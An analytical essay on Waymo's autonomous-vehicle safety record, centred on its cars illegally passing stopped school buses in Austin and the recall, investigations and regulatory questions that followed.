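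Deaths are still too rare to show much about whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than average. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with that death rate would have about 2.4 deaths, on average, in Waymo's first 200 million miles. Even so, it would have about a 9% chance of having none. The national average is also only a rough guide, because city streets and freeways have different death rates.

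The evidence still supports a substantial reduction in injuries on the roads where Waymo operates. It is much weaker evidence that the cars follow driving norms, because breaking a norm usually doesn't cause a crash. If one in 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, a fleet could make 25 such passes with a 99.75% chance of injuring no children, so its injury record would probably not reveal the violations. When The Independent asked about such passes, Waymo replied that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure may be accurate, but it doesn't show how often the cars pass school buses illegally.

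The city of Austin documented 230 problems with self-driving cars between 2023 and March 2026, according to the Tribune, including near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. It recorded only two collisions involving a self-driving car in 2024, while federal records show more, though fewer than two dozen.

A low impact speed can also leave it unclear whether a car followed driving norms. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

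That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver may have slowed down earlier. If the car had room to brake from 17 mph to 6, the same braking over the same distance would have brought it to a complete stop from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)). A slightly slower approach could therefore have prevented the collision, if the child had run out at the same point. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. That question requires a judgement about reasonable driving, and it can't be settled by looking at the speed limit or the car's reaction time.

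### The school buses in Austin

FOX 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses* explains Texas's explicit rule about stopped school buses. When a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the bus moves, the lights go off or the bus driver signals that they can go. The one exception is for drivers on the other side of a median or an unpaved strip.

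On 20 August 2025, the day after Austin's schools reopened, Waymo issued a software release that changed how its cars predicted what others intended to do. The cars were already designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was holding the bus up. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus was still signalling.

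Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus.

The public first learned of the problem when a Waymo in Atlanta drove round a school bus while students were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

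Bus drivers in Austin hadn't reported any violations, but after the news from Atlanta, the school district's police reviewed footage from cameras on the buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They found that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November. The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of the videos. In one, a car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

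#### The recall and the second failure

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The school district asked the company to stop operating at the start and end of the school day, and the company refused. In a letter of 20 November, the district counted five violations that month after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). These violations don't show that the fix failed, because the latest was on 14 November and some cars didn't receive the fix until the 17th.

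Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether it would suspend service at those times and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but again declined to suspend service. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove, but it put the fault and the remedy on the public record.

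More violations followed. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and had issued 25 tickets by early March.

The best-documented case happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. Three cars passed the bus in a neighbouring lane. The Waymo then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it.

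Five human drivers therefore broke the same rule within about a minute, and the software at first did better than any of them. But the person it asked for help gave it the wrong answer. The case raises doubts about having an AV copy local drivers, and also about having it ask a human when it is unsure.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The NTSB hasn't yet announced a probable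 cause.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, that is real progress, but the schools were closed for part of that time. A citation also depends on somebody recording the violation, and Waymo's first known case didn't lead to a citation.

### A clear rule that the cars still broke

The meaning of the rule was settled, so a gap in the law did not cause this failure. The cars had usually started to obey the rule, but a second instruction, about not holding up buses, then displaced it. An engineer writing a rulebook would rank staying put for a school bus above clearing its path, and Waymo essentially did that in its remedy. The software no longer gives "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" priority over remaining stationary.

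The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* suggests that Waymo's cars were picking up dangerous human habits as the company made them more assertive. The recall report, which is the company's own account, gives a different and more specific cause. A car that moves out of a bus's way is following a reasonable custom in a situation where the custom shouldn't apply.

The faulty release also can't explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations dated 25 September or later, but Austin's 19 violations began in August. Atlanta's violations, nine by Blad's count, go back to May 2025, three months before the release. The fix could have fully corrected the release's defect without addressing other causes, such as failure to recognise that a bus was signalling. Waymo worked with the district to record bus lights in various patterns and conditions, which suggests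 that recognition was part of the problem.

The fix seems to have worked partially, which isn't good enough for a rule meant to protect children. In Austin, violations fell from roughly 1.5 a week (19 in about twelve weeks) to about 0.4 a week (six in the next sixteen weeks). The later period included school holidays, but the drop still looks real. The word "majority" in NHTSA's notice doesn't rule out an improvement, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before and the company was also expanding.

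Travis Pickford, an assistant chief in the district's police, told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is fair for an individual ticketed driver, but less so for human drivers as a group. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's statement that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, and that it performed better around buses than they did.

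Outsiders can't check that second claim, because nobody has published what share of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus were Waymo's. At 10,000 violations in a 40-week school year, human drivers would have committed about 7,250 in the 29 weeks in which Waymo received 25 tickets, or 290 for each Waymo ticket. Waymo therefore did better than average only if its cars made up more than about one in 290 of those vehicles. If human violations have fallen, as the district reports, the required share would be larger.

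### How other people adapt

People learn about AVs while engineers adjust the software. In 2018 the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball used a game between a pedestrian and a car to analyse Rodney Brooks's prediction that people would stop waiting for AVs at crossings. Pedestrians have reason to hesitate when a human driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop, but a reliably cautious AV removes that reason. Millard-Ball concluded that AVs could help make city centres friendlier to people on foot, but that they would be slow there, which might put people off using them.

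An example with invented numbers shows how the change might happen. Suppose waiting for a gap takes 20 seconds, and a pedestrian would wait up to a million seconds to avoid being hit. If one human driver in 10,000 wouldn't stop, the risk of stepping out is as bad for her as a 100-second wait, so she waits for the gap. If only one AV in a million wouldn't stop, the risk is as bad as a one-second wait, so she steps out rather than wait 20 seconds.

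A pedestrian who can recognise an AV can act on this immediately. One who can't should compare 20 seconds with the average cost across all traffic. If *h* is the share of human drivers, she should step out when

100*h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) < 20,

which means when *h* is below about 19%. The custom might therefore hold steady for years as AVs spread and then change quite suddenly. The same software could fit the norms of 2026 and cause long delays once most cars are AVs.

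Field evidence so far is less dramatic. In 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and observed 67 pedestrians and cyclists who met the apparently empty car at a crossing and a traffic circle. People generally handled these encounters smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to use it. Because these were first encounters, the study can't show how people behave after many.

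Drivers may adapt as well. In a small Dutch field test published in 2022, Shubham Soni and colleagues found that drivers who had heard good things about AVs accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated than in front of an ordinary one. Smaller gaps leave less room for error if the next software release makes the cars behave differently. No one appears to have published a count of how crossing or merging behaviour has changed in a city where AVs have operated for several years. Such a count would be the best test of Millard-Ball's prediction.

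Public services have already changed their routines. During a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, which took another route. Officials said the delay hadn't significantly affected care. The Tribune reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a garage within about a minute and a half of reaching it. A local transport advocate pointed out that no system for doing this had existed four years earlier. The adaptation worked, but the city's officers had to learn it, and Dallas was still working out its procedures after the cars had arrived.

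Adaptation can also go too far. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* cites the historian Peter Norton's account of how, in the 1920s, the car industry and motoring organisations helped turn Americans who had used the whole street into "pedestrians", or "jaywalkers" if they crossed in the wrong place. If people step out in front of AVs, cities could similarly put up fences or fine those who do it. AVs would then fit the norms because officials had changed how pedestrians were expected to behave.

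### One mistake in thousands of cars

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, whereas cars that run the same software release tend to make the same one. Suppose human drivers mishandle 0.5% of encounters with some hazard. Suppose an AV fleet handles the hazard perfectly with nineteen releases out of twenty, but mishandles 10% of encounters with the other. The fleet's long-run average is also 0.5%, but all its mistakes occur while the faulty release is in use. An agency that looks only at the average will miss that period of higher risk.

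Shared software also makes a fault easier to correct across a fleet once engineers find it. Waymo could update more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, whereas Austin has to ticket its human drivers individually to change their behavior. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly someone notices the fault.

Crash counts are a slow way to detect that a new release is worse. At two million miles a week, a release covers eight million miles in four weeks and, at the rate in the IIHS study, would have about ten crashes. A release with a 30% higher crash rate would average 13, but an unchanged fleet would have 13 or more by chance about one time in five. The company therefore also needs to track sudden braking, complaints and recorded violations, and to rerun old problem cases before each release. The school-bus fault came from an update to the prediction software, so testing only that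 software might not have revealed it.

### Who agreed to the risk

Unlike a passenger who chooses to get into an AV, a child getting off a school bus doesn't choose to share the road with one. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* draws on the sociologist Brian Wynne, who described technology as a large real-time experiment because nobody can fully know its effects beforehand. The Austin school district's lawyer objected to such an experiment when she wrote that Waymo couldn't go on endangering students "while it attempts to implement a fix".

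Waymo's defenders can reply that nobody agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted people either, and that keeping safer cars off the road would cause injuries of its own. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't justify refusing a limited precaution, since Waymo could have paused near schools for only part of the day. A pause of four hours each school day would have affected 20 of the week's 168 hours. Those are busy hours, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, but Waymo alone decided that these drawbacks were too great.

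The public normally consents to a shared risk through elected governments, because no one can ask every pedestrian. Texas has barred cities from regulating AVs since 2017. A single set of rules makes it easier for companies to operate across the state, but it leaves the communities where failures happen with little power beyond issuing tickets. Those communities should at least know how often the cars fail, but NHTSA's incident count is confidential, which makes that harder.

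### Supervising software that keeps changing

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before a car goes on the road. The agency steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Companies must report crashes involving AVs, but they don't have to report a car passing a school bus without hitting anybody. In this case the evidence came from bystanders, bus cameras and the company's own monitoring.

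Recall law dates from a time when owners took defective cars to a garage, but Waymo had finished its repair before it filed the recall. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the company favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software it can update. Simpler paperwork may be justified, but the later recall query shows why regulators should keep checking a remedy after a company declares it complete.

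States add their own permits. California moved in the opposite direction from staged opening when it banned driverless Waymos from freeways. The Texas Tribune reported in March that from the end of May, Texas would require operators to obtain state authorisation and certify in writing that their cars are "capable of operating in compliance" with traffic law. It isn't obvious whether a car that stops for nearly every school bus is "capable" of complying, so even the rule for supervising AVs leaves some cases unclear.

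Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives regulators broader powers. Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation after launch. They must also monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish reports on it. Inspectors will be able to investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does. However, the government has planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then, so these powers have not yet been properly tested.

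United Nations rules deal with software updates most directly. Regulation No. 156 applies in countries that use the UN's vehicle approval system, but the United States doesn't use that system. The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a certified process for managing updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an approved system. If it does, the update can't go out until the authorities extend the approval.

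The manufacturer's assessment is the weak point. Waymo didn't intend its August release to change how its cars responded to school buses, so a company in the same position might sincerely report that the update had no such effect. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, which negotiators scheduled for a vote in June 2026, would also require companies to provide a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and to monitor and report what happens in service.

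London and Danks argue in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that ordinary vehicle regulation is poorly suited to AVs, and they propose staged approval modelled on how regulators handle new drugs. Researchers first give a drug to a few people under close observation, then to more, and doctors continue to report side effects after it goes on sale. The comparison fits the staged introduction of AVs well, but an AV's software may change many times a year after approval, whereas a drug's formula stays the same.

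Regulators can't repeat a full trial for every release, but they could require companies to test each one against a growing collection of earlier failures, including the stopped school bus and the police officer hidden behind a van. If companies had to share these cases, engineers could learn from a competitor's car that illegally passed a bus before their own cars made the same mistake. Companies now have a reason to keep such cases private, because finding them took a great deal of driving.
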